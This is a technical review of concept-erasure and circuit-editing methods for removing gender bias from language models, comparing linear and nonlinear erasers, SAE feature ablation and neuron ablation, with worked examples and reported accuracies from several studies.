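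How much gender bias an edit appears to remove depends partly on how the classifier was trained. Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on male professors and female nurses. The Pythia-70M classifier relied mostly on gender, but the Gemma-2-2B classifier relied mostly on profession, with 86% profession accuracy and 64% gender accuracy on balanced data. Because the Gemma-2-2B classifier had little gender bias to remove, they reversed the test and ablated profession features to improve the prediction of gender. Yin and colleagues, however, report a biased Gemma-2-2B classifier that leaned towards gender, with 69.6% profession accuracy and 79.5% gender accuracy. Training settings can produce such differences. When Karvonen and colleagues trained on large batches, gender accuracy on Gemma-2-2B fell below 55%.

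The score later became part of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the score measures what it should. In one check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Because the features were known, Chanin could also construct a perfect dictionary, which contained true features and gave their exact strengths. The score ranked this dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when ten features were ablated, the usual setting.

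Ablating more features made the score a worse measure of SAE quality. With ten features ablated, the score correlated at 0.65 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features. The correlation fell to −0.31 with 50 features and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. A plausible reason is that a good SAE needs only a few features to represent the unwanted concept, so ablating hundreds destroys mostly unrelated information. A poor SAE may spread the concept over so many features that a large ablation still helps. Even with ten features, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data.

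The problems also appeared on a real model. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 features ablated, the score declined as training went on, which would mean that the SAEs were getting worse. With ten features ablated, it declined for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score.

This weakens the case that newer SAEs would make such edits more precise. Karvonen and colleagues found that two newer designs scored well above the standard one on Gemma-2-2B, but a higher score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE separates concepts more cleanly. The accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured directly on Pythia-70M are not affected.

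## How much of the concept is left after each kind of edit

A profession classifier can stop relying on gender while the activations it reads still contain gender information. To measure how much remains, researchers train new probes on the edited activations, including nonlinear probes, which linear erasure is not designed to block. They have often done this for linear erasure but rarely for circuit edits. The evidence that circuit edits leave a concept in the activations comes mostly from how the edits work and from behavioural tests.

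### A concept that only nonlinear probes can read

Suppose activations have two coordinates and take only four values, all equally common. Activations for women are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and those for men are at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. Gender can still be determined from the product of the two coordinates, which is $1$ for women and $-1$ for men.

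| Activation | Gender | $x_1 x_2$ | $\lvert x_1 + x_2 \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | Woman | 1 | 2 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | Woman | 1 | 2 |
| $(1, -1)$ | Man | −1 | 0 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | Man | −1 | 0 |

A probe does not even need to multiply. Two neurons that output zero for negative inputs can compute the last column:

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) = \lvert x_1 + x_2 \rvert.$$

A transformer's own blocks of neurons can do much the same, which is why concept scrubbing puts an eraser at every layer.

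### Gender after linear erasure in 13 language models

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested how much gender information nonlinear probes can recover after linear erasure with LEACE. They ran 12,000 biographies from Bias in Bios through 13 open language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and fitted LEACE to the activations halfway through each model. They then trained a small neural network to predict gender from the erased activations. On new biographies, the network was right 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the same gender. The highest accuracy was 88.9%, for Llama-3.2-3B.

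They ran the same test on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on whether a response is safe. They also tried an extra step after LEACE, which deletes the two directions in which the spread of the activations differs most between the classes. In the four-point example, women vary only along $(1, 1)$ and men only along $(1, -1)$, so the difference between their covariance matrices is

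$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the nonlinear probe's average accuracy for each concept.

| Concept | Constant guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and the covariance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

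The extra step removed almost all the information about sycophancy that the probe could still detect. For gender, it removed only about a quarter of the probe's advantage over a constant guess, so most of the remaining gender information takes some other nonlinear form.

These accuracies are best read as lower bounds. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe did no better than a constant guess after LEACE, but reached 60.6% after the covariance step. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the probe must have missed gender information that was still there after LEACE.

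### Erasers that match whole distributions

Nonlinear erasers try to make the entire distribution of activations the same for women and men, where LEACE equalises only the means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with an orthogonal projection. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the difference between the projected distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy,

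$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{w}')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{m}, \mathbf{m}')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{m})],$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ are the activations of two random women, and $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{m}'$ those of two random men. The kernel $k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \exp(-\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ scores how close two activations are. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

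In the four-point example, the squared distance between two people of the same gender is 0 or 8, and between a woman and a man it is always 4. With $\sigma^2 = 2$, the discrepancy is therefore $1 + e^{-2} - 2e^{-1}$, or about 0.40. Deleting $x_1$ leaves half of each group at $(0, 1)$ and half at $(0, -1)$. The discrepancy falls to zero, so no probe of any kind can recover gender, and $x_2$ is unchanged. LEOPARD uses gradient descent to search for such a projection, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

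Saillenfest and Lemberger applied an orthogonal version of LEACE to BERT's activations, then LEOPARD. When they kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions brought both figures to 54.1%. Gender accuracy was then within a point of the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender, but the profession classifier had lost about a third of its correct answers.

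The ranking of erasers also depends on how one measures what is left of the concept. After FaRM, an older nonlinear method that Saillenfest and Lemberger reran, a probe predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy, a worse result than LEOPARD's. But encoding the gender labels with the probe's help took 237 kilobits after FaRM and 194 after LEOPARD, so FaRM hid gender better by that measure.

A projection can remove only some kinds of difference. If women's activations were more spread out than men's in every direction, that difference would remain after any projection that didn't delete everything. Erasers that train a neural network can reshape the activations more freely.

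One of these is Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti built around the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026). HSIC measures how strongly smooth functions of the activation correlate with functions of the label, and adds up the squares of those strengths. In the four-point example, $x_1 x_2$ would be one such function of the activation. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the activations and the label are statistically independent.

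A network trained only to minimise HSIC with gender could output the same vector for everyone. Obliviator therefore also rewards dependence between the new activations and the original ones, and between the new activations and the profession labels if the user has them. These goals conflict, so it proceeds gradually. After each round of training, it solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the activations that are closely related to the information worth keeping but uncorrelated with gender. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

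Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes on BERT nearly to that of a constant guess, while the best earlier method they tested left it about 8 points above that level. Profession accuracy held up better on Llama-3.2-1B and on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than on BERT, and on the DeepSeek model it fell only slightly when Obliviator could use profession labels. They conclude that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession accuracy depends on how a particular model entangles the two, and does not necessarily reflect a real-world link between them.

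### Giving the label to a decoder

A method from October 2026 retains more. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns each activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a code $e(\mathbf{x})$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ that reconstructs the activation from the code and the gender label $c$. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - d(e(\mathbf{x}), c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(\mathbf{x}), c).$$

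The decoder is given the label, so the code does not need to contain it, and the second term penalises the code if it does. In the four-point example, where the label is 1 for women and −1 for men, the encoder can keep only $x_1$. On its own, $x_1$ contains no information about gender, and the decoder can still compute $x_2$ as the label times $x_1$.

Simai and colleagues prove that this ideal result is the best possible. If a code $Z$ is independent of the concept $C$, the information it contains about the original activation $X$ is

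$$I(X; Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the activation given only the label, and it depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty that remains given the code as well, and perfect reconstruction makes it zero. So no other code that is independent of the concept can contain more information about the activation. The theorem describes a network that achieves both perfect reconstruction and independence from the concept, but training may not achieve either.

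Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on BERT, with gender accuracy about the same for both. The table shows their results beside LEOPARD's. The gender column gives the accuracy of nonlinear probes. Simai and colleagues used a stronger probe, so the comparison between papers is rough.

| Method, on BERT | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
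| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Between 200 and 500 passes through the data, their method reduced gender accuracy from 60.4% to 54.7%, but profession accuracy also fell, from 76.3% to 72.3%. On Llama-3.2-1B, profession accuracy stayed at about 81%, close to the original 83%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

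Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose women and men are equally common, and let $T$ be the total variation distance between the professions of the two groups. Someone who knows only a person's profession can guess their gender correctly $(1 + T)/2$ of the time. A profession classifier whose answers are independent of gender can be right at most $1 - T/2$ of the time, because its answers cannot match both groups' distributions at once. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* reports that gender can be guessed from profession with 62% accuracy in Bias in Bios, which makes $T$ about 0.24 and the limit about 88%. BERT's classifier is already below this limit at 80%, so the link between gender and profession does not by itself force accuracy down to 74%, let alone 54%. Much of the loss must come from the erasers and from the way BERT represents the two concepts.

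Simai and colleagues also tried other kinds of probe on the erased codes. These probes predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for a constant guess. The researchers then used two datasets of tweets, with a dialect-based proxy for race as the concept, and ran a direct statistical test of independence 20 times at each sample size. The test never detected a dependence with 1,000 tweets per test, but with 5,000 it detected one 13 times on one dataset and 10 times on the other. The erasure was therefore strong but incomplete, and detecting the remaining dependence took thousands of examples.

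The rest of a language model also can't use the code as an activation until someone decodes it with a gender label. When Simai and colleagues did this at the end of Llama-2-7B, new probes still recovered the person's original gender 63% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Obliviator has a similar drawback, since its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation. Both methods are better suited to training a classifier on erased data than to editing a running model.

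### Small edits towards typical activations

MANCE, the method that Avitan and colleagues propose, returns activations of the original size. It rests on the hypothesis that natural activations fill only a small, curved part of the space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. Each round has three steps:

1. Use a nonlinear gender probe to find, for each activation, the direction that changes the prediction fastest.
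2. Look up the nearest unedited activations and keep only the part of that direction along which these neighbours vary.
3. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The procedure runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and the covariance step first. It took about eight minutes on one model, compared with under four seconds for LEACE.

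Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings, covering three concepts in 13 language models and 40 face attributes in an image model, each with two sets of other attributes to preserve. For gender, MANCE++ reduced the nonlinear probe's accuracy from 74.3% to 53.9%, the same as a constant guess, and lowered profession accuracy by only 1.4 points on average. It reached the level of a constant guess in three of the 13 models when the allowed loss was one point, and in 12 when it was five points. Obliviator reached that level in none of the models with the five-point limit. Restricting the edits to natural directions seems to matter, since a version without the restriction left the probe's accuracy 6 to 10 points above that of a constant guess across the three language concepts.

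On faces, edits did more damage to attributes that overlapped with the target. MANCE++ could edit 39 of the 40 attributes with at most one point of damage to the five attributes least correlated with the target, but only 19 with that little damage to the five most correlated, such as lipstick and beards for the attribute "male".

Complete erasure at a loss of 1.4 points would be a large improvement on the results for BERT, but there are reasons to doubt that the erasure is complete. A probe can predict the profession and then guess the gender more common in it. If profession is almost as readable as before, this should still beat always guessing the same gender by a few points, unless the classifier's mistakes happen to cancel the association between profession and gender. The probe was also small and trained for only 200 steps, and the same kind of probe had failed to detect gender information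 in Gemma-3-12B. Avitan and colleagues also report the round in which the probe came closest to a constant guess, which favours rounds where the probe happened to train badly. They acknowledge that their figures hold for one kind of probe and do not guarantee the same result for others.

### Linear information that survives on new data

Linear erasure can also fail at its aim of making a concept undetectable to linear probes. After Razdan and Balamurugan fitted LEACE to 120 examples, new linear probes still reached 66% accuracy. Accuracy was 89% both with no edit and after deleting one random direction, so LEACE did remove much of the signal. It most likely missed the rest because 120 examples are too few to estimate the difference between the class means accurately in 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions.

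The size of the error is easy to estimate in a simplified case. Suppose every coordinate varies independently within each class with standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are 60 examples per class. The estimated difference between the means then has an error variance of $\sigma^2/30$ in each coordinate. Over 1,536 coordinates this adds up to about $51\sigma^2$, an error of length $7\sigma$. If the true difference has length $5\sigma$, most of the estimated direction is noise. Deleting it leaves

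$$5\sigma\sqrt{\frac{51}{25 + 51}} \approx 4.1\sigma$$

of the true difference in place. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the error smaller, but the problem is the same.

A probe can learn to use this remainder only from examples the eraser has not seen, so Razdan and Balamurugan set aside 40 examples to train each probe and another 40 to test it. Avitan and colleagues trained their probes on the same biographies as their erasers, so their 74.3% reflects nonlinear information, and their test could miss this kind of linear remainder.

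### What the ablated features do not cover

Circuit edits don't guarantee how much of a concept they remove. After SHIFT, the profession classifier's answers matched gender only 54% of the time, but a new probe trained on the edited activations could predict gender much more accurately.

One place a probe could still find gender after a feature edit is the SAE's reconstruction error, which the edit doesn't change. Suppose an activation contains $+1$ along some direction for women and $-1$ for men. If the gender features reconstruct $\pm 0.9$ of this, the error contains the other $\pm 0.1$. Ablating the features removes 99% of the gender-related variance along that direction, but a probe can multiply what is left by ten and, if little else varies along that direction, still classify everyone correctly.

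An error that makes up only 1% of the variance, the low end of the range Marks and colleagues measured in Pythia-70M, could in principle be enough to recover gender completely. That depends on how much unrelated variation hides the signal. Later layers could also amplify what remains, although a classifier trained before the edit will usually respond to it only weakly.

### Backup components

Ablation can also fail to stop the model from using a concept, because another component does the same job. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ both have strength 2 for women and 0 for men, and the output is

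$$y = \max(a, b).$$

For a woman the output is 2. Ablating either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves it at $\max(0, 2) = 2$, while ablating both brings it to 0.

| Ablated | Output for women | Output for men |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 |

A search that ablates one feature at a time would register both as unimportant and leave them in place. Gradients do not solve the problem. If $a$ is slightly stronger, at 2.1, only small changes in $a$ affect the output, so attribution patching predicts that ablating $a$ will lower the output by 2.1 and that ablating $b$ will do nothing. An editor who trusts these estimates would ablate $a$ alone, and the output would fall only from 2.1 to 2.

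Testing features in pairs would reveal the backup, but the number of pairs grows quickly. SHIFT's circuit of 67 features has 2,211 pairs, and a set of 10,000 features has about 50 million. Repeating the search on the edited model takes less compute. With $a$ gone, ablating $b$ lowers the output by 2, so a second search would find $b$. INLP similarly trains a new probe after each deletion. With either method, nobody knows in advance how many rounds are enough, and each round can remove other abilities too.

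Some of the backup heads in GPT-2 small stay largely inactive until the main heads stop working, so they can be harder to find than $b$, which is active all along. Not every ability has a backup, however. Chen and colleagues compared two circuits and found that removing either one was enough to stop the model from doing the task.

### Names and explicit statements of gender

A circuit can also be specific to one way of expressing a concept. A small experiment tested which attention heads in GPT-2 small determine the pronoun in sentences such as "Alice gave Bob the book because", where the right continuation is "she". Ablating five of the model's 144 heads reduced the average score difference between the right and wrong pronouns from 0.107 to −0.038. When the names were neutral and the sentence stated the gender, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because", the same ablation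 did not weaken the model's preference for the right pronoun and, if anything, slightly strengthened it.

This evidence is preliminary because the experiment used only 20 sentences of each kind and the model's preference was weak to begin with. It does show how an edit could pass a test on names and still leave the model other ways to determine gender. Ablating the candidate heads did not reduce the model's preference on the explicit sentences, so the experiment did not find the heads responsible for it. That preference may depend on many heads, or on blocks of neurons that the search did not cover.

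The negative score is a separate problem, because a model that had lost all information about gender would not prefer the wrong pronoun to the right one. The average here is too close to zero to prove anything, but a strong preference for wrong pronouns would mean that the model still distinguished women from men and had swapped their pronouns. An editor should therefore check that the model prefers neither pronoun, which is a stricter test than checking that it no longer prefers the right one.

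### A model that stops writing French but still understands it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) provides the clearest case of an ability surviving a feature edit. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, ablating a single SAE feature specific to French suppressed the model's ability to write French. The model still understood French, and its general reasoning, as measured by the broad multiple-choice test MMLU, remained intact. The study concludes that such edits change what a model tends to produce but not what it knows.

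That conclusion fits a feature that helps choose the output language. A model needs to recognise French words to understand them, but it can do this without the components that later select French words to write. Other feature edits might remove more of the concept, either because the ablated feature contributes to comprehension or because several features are ablated together. For gender, the corresponding test would be whether a model that no longer writes "she" can still work out whom "she" refers to.

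### Information a model holds and information it uses

Linear erasure targets the information a probe can read, while a circuit edit targets the information the model uses. A model may stop using information it still contains, so the 74% that a nonlinear probe achieves after LEACE and the 54% that remains after SHIFT cannot be used to rank the two methods.

The test should depend on who will have access to the activations. A recruiter who runs one fixed classifier mainly needs its answers not to depend on gender. A company that shares activations has to assume that the recipients will train their own probes, including nonlinear ones. The edited Gemma 3 would satisfy someone who wants no French in the output, but not someone who wants a model that cannot read French.

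## What else is damaged when gender is removed

An edit can also remove too much. Circuit editing assumes that the components carrying a concept do little else. With gender, the ability most at risk is closely related to the bias being removed. An edit that stops a model from associating nurses with women may also stop it from using "she" for a sister.

### Circuits for factual and stereotypical gender

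Veloso and Schütze built GKnow to measure this risk. Each sentence has a subject that hints at a gender and an answer that should match it. Either can use a pronoun, a name, an explicit word such as "female", a noun such as "sister", or a stereotype such as "nurse" or "nurturing person". A sentence counts as stereotypical if its subject or answer relies on a stereotype, and as factual otherwise. The benchmark has 91,490 sentences, and Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of them.

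Veloso and Schütze looked for circuits in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, on eight tasks. The answer is a pronoun in four of the tasks and a gender word such as "female" in the other four. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between components using integrated gradients, with five steps between the original sentence and a version with the subject's gender reversed. They then added the highest-scoring connections to the circuit, 10,000 at a time, until it recovered about 80% of the model's behaviour. Even 100,000 connections are less than 7% of the total.

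They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table shows the faithfulness scores, where 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

| Model and answer | Stereotype circuit, own task | Stereotype circuit, factual tasks | Factual circuits, stereotype task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pronouns | 0.89 | 0.87–0.97 | 0.55–0.75 |
| Llama, gender words | 0.80 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.42–0.71 |
| Olmo, pronouns | 1.02 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.91 |
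| Olmo, gender words | 0.79 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.62–0.72 |

The stereotype circuits worked about as well on factual sentences as on stereotypical ones, but the factual circuits worked less well on stereotypical sentences, especially in Llama. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled.

The asymmetry could mean that a stereotype circuit contains the factual one plus some components that link "nurse" to women. It could also come from how Veloso and Schütze altered the sentences. To reverse the gender of "nurse", they replaced it with an explicit word such as "male" rather than a stereotypically male job. The original and altered sentences therefore differ in factual gender too, so the method would give high scores to connections that carry factual gender even when the task concerns a stereotype.

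The circuits have fewer connections in common than these scores suggest. Llama's stereotype circuit for gender words scored a perfect 1.00 on sentences with a pronoun as subject, yet it and the circuit for those sentences shared only 8% of their combined connections. A difference in size could explain the low overlap, since a circuit of 8,000 connections contained entirely within one of 100,000 would also give 8%.

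High faithfulness also does not prove that removing a stereotype circuit would damage factual gender, because the model might have other ways to get from "sister" to "she". Veloso and Schütze ablated individual neurons, which they selected separately, rather than the circuits.

### Ablating the neurons behind stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the probability of the expected answer. They then zeroed the 10 or 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical gender words.

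| Neurons ablated | Stereotyped answer | Factually correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama, 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| Llama, 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| Olmo, none | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Olmo, 10 | 56.3% | 85.5% |
| Olmo, 50 | 56.3% | 82.8% |

In Llama, the stereotyped and correct answers both fell, but the stereotyped one fell further. Ablating random neurons in Llama made no difference, so the damage came from the targeted neurons. In Olmo, ablating 50 neurons lowered both answers by about 7 points, so the edit was not selective.

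A second benchmark, DiFair, gives a similar result. It uses sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit and measures the gap between the probabilities of male and female words. The gap should be small in neutral sentences and large in sentences that reveal someone's gender. Ablating 50 neurons in Llama shrank the gap from 6.5 to 2.2 points in neutral sentences and from 45.6 to 15.3 where the gender was clear, a drop of about two thirds in each case. In Olmo, both gaps shrank by about half. The ablation seems to have weakened gender in general rather than stereotypes specifically.

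A researcher who used only ordinary bias benchmarks would have seen a modest improvement and missed this damage. StereoSet, for example, compares a stereotypical completion with an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one, and does not check factual gender. The stereotypical completion became slightly less likely in both models, although the change in Llama was not statistically significant.

Even the improvement in Llama is smaller than it looks. The percentages in the table are shares of three possible answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender, and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". On stereotypical sentences, the neutral share rose from 3% to 29%, while the opposite gender's share fell from 29% to 24%. Llama gave fewer gendered answers, but 66% of those still matched the stereotype, compared with 70% before.

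The way Veloso and Schütze chose the neurons may explain this. They scored each neuron by its effect on the expected answer, not on the difference between the two genders. Suppose neuron $g$ adds 2.5 to the model's scores for both "she" and "he", while neuron $d$ adds 0.4 to "she" and subtracts 0.4 from "he". The score for "they" is 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

| Ablated | "she" | "he" | "they" |
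|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| $g$ | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| $d$ | 48% | 48% | 4% |

Only $d$ carries the stereotype, but $g$ ranks higher because ablating it lowers the probability of "she" slightly more. Ablating $g$ gives a result very similar to the one in Llama. I chose the numbers to make that comparison easy.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. In Olmo, one of the neurons that several GKnow tasks share promotes "they", "he" and "she" alike. Veloso and Schütze ablated just five neurons in Olmo, which damaged its grammar as well as its handling of gender. On stereotypical sentences that call for a personal pronoun, the number of personal pronouns among its top ten predictions fell from 308 to 130, and the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

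Veloso and Schütze tried two remedies, but neither solved the problem. The first was to ablate only neurons that appeared in the stereotypical set and in no factual set. This spared factual gender, but ablating 50 such neurons left the stereotyped answer at 68%. The second was mean ablation. In Llama, it affected both kinds of gender less, with the stereotyped answer at 61.5% and the correct one at 88.2%. In Olmo, it lowered the stereotyped answer by 14 points and the correct one by 33.

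### Neurons that everything depends on

*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) traces how Llama-7B continues "The nurse is a" with "woman" and "The guard is a" with "man". Some of the neurons it identifies clearly concern gender. One in layer 20 has a strength of 1.09 after "nurse" and −0.03 after "guard", and it promotes "herself", "mother", "daughter" and "sister". These words are female by definition, so switching this neuron off to weaken a stereotype would also remove some support for them.

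The search also found neurons in the earliest layers that respond to the marker at the start of every text. They contribute to the gendered answer, but also to much else. Setting two of them to zero lowered accuracy on a reading comprehension test from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model's answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1 because neurons in later layers that promote "eight" fired much more weakly.

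A high score for gender is not enough reason to ablate a neuron. Yu and Ananiadou choose neurons by both their direct contribution to the answer and the effect of intervening on them. They report that edits chosen this way reduced bias in five models while preserving the models' other abilities.

### SAE features in Gemma-2-9B

SAE features might separate stereotypes from facts better than neurons do. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to label each one "Male" or "Female". For names, they measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the labels departed from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

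$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)},$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the model's labels and $R$ gives each gender one half.

Shan and Mueller ranked features by their estimated effect on the labels for names and ablated the top 100 in each layer. Bias on professions fell by 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644, and accuracy on names rose from 87.3% to 88.0%. They conclude that stereotyping and recognizing gender rely on separate mechanisms.

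However, the reduction in bias is very small. The figures appear to use base-2 logarithms, since one of the values for race is too high for natural logarithms. On that scale, a divergence of 0.686 corresponds to giving each profession one gender 94% of the time, and 0.644 corresponds to 93%. The divergence did not change for most of the 41 professions. It fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors, and these three drops account for nearly all of the average reduction.

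It is also odd that accuracy on names survived. Shan and Mueller picked these features because they seemed to matter for labelling names, so ablating them should have made that task harder. Perhaps other features took over, or perhaps the selected ones had little to do with gender. The highest-ranked features that they describe respond to numbers and dates, technical terms, and programming code. Shan and Mueller interpret these as proxies for competence, which the model associates with particular groups, but the features may instead help the model follow the task's format.

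Two other results fit that second possibility. When the prompt asked for the label before the name, ablation still reduced gender bias but also lowered accuracy on names. Ablating the features selected on professions reduced bias by 3.5%, but it also made the model's output 70.5% harder for a second language model, GPT-2 Large, to predict, which is a sign of messier formatting.

The strongest evidence for selective removal comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that test whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the occupation. Ablating features selected on professions raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6% and left accuracy on the rest almost unchanged, at about 82%. An edit that removes a stereotype but keeps the ability to use pronouns should have this effect. But three other ways of choosing features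 raised accuracy nearly as much, to between 78.3% and 78.9%, although two of them had not reduced bias on the lists of professions. Without a comparison to random features, it is hard to know how much the choice of features mattered.

Results for other concepts varied widely. Ablating features selected on names cut racial bias on professions by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points, but ablating only the features that both methods selected nearly doubled the bias. Ablating features that affect predictions about education made the model answer "Bachelor" for almost every profession. It also reduced gender bias by 9.7%, more than ablating the features selected for gender did.

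### Why the two studies disagree

Veloso and Schütze found that stereotypes are hard to separate from facts, but Shan and Mueller were able to separate them well. The two studies ablated different components and used different models and tests. They also differed in how much they changed the model, which may matter most.

Ablating ten neurons in Llama lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by 6% of its original value, and the model still preferred the correct answer in 98.9% of factual sentences. In Shan and Mueller's study of Gemma-2-9B, bias also fell by 6% and recognition was preserved. The two measures of bias are not equivalent, but in both studies a small edit did little damage. Llama was seriously damaged only when 50 neurons were ablated, which lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by almost a third. Shan and Mueller report no comparably large reduction in gender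 bias for Gemma.

The tests also differ in what they can detect. Labelling names as male or female tests only one narrow use of factual gender, and accuracy changes only when a label changes, so it can miss a loss of confidence. GKnow measures probabilities and covers pronouns and nouns as well as names.

The type of component ablated probably matters too. In the SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, ablating features worked far better than ablating the same number of neurons. That is the most direct comparison of the two for selective removal, but it did not test whether the model could still use "she" correctly.

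The choice of model may also explain some of the difference, because the same procedure was more selective in Llama than in Olmo. Separating these explanations would require ablating both neurons and features in one model, at several strengths, and comparing the loss of factual gender at equal reductions in bias.

### Fine-tuning only the selected heads

Researchers can also retrain the selected components instead of switching them off. An early example is *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* by Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), who used three methods to find the attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry gender from a profession to a later pronoun. All three methods chose five of the heads. They then fine-tuned only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns.

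| Components fine-tuned | Increase in perplexity | Improvement on CrowS-Pairs | Improvement on WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 44.2% | −1.4% | 4.6% |
| Ten random heads | 17.0% | −0.2% | 1.9% |
| Ten heads, causal mediation | 16.6% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Ten heads, learned mask | 17.5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

Fine-tuning ten heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, much less than fine-tuning the whole model did. The increase was almost the same for selected heads as for random ones. Only the selected heads reduced bias on the CrowS-Pairs test, but on WinoBias, another bias test, they did no better than random heads. The ability to choose between "himself" and "herself" was essentially unchanged, so fine-tuning only ten heads preserved at least one use of factual gender.

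### Correlated concepts in linear erasure

Linear erasure does not depend on finding the right components, but it can damage any concept that correlates with gender. The minimum loss follows from the definition of linear guardedness. Let $z$ be gender and $t$ another concept, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. Then

$$t = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e,$$

where $e$ is the part of $t$ that does not correlate with gender. After erasure, no linear prediction $\hat{t}$ made from the activations has any covariance with $z$, so

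$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{t}, t) = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{t}, e).$$

A linear probe can therefore explain at most a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variance in $t$, however carefully someone designs the eraser.

The loss grows from negligible to large as the correlation strengthens. In a dataset with equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, if women make up 55% of the nurses and 45% of the surgeons, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the unavoidable loss is 1% of the variance in occupation. If they make up 90% and 15%, $\rho$ is about 0.75 and the loss is about 56%, so a linear probe can explain at most 44% of the variance. Across all the professions in Bias in Bios, LEACE lowered the accuracy of BERT's classifier by only two points, but the loss could be much greater for a pair of professions as segregated as in the second example.

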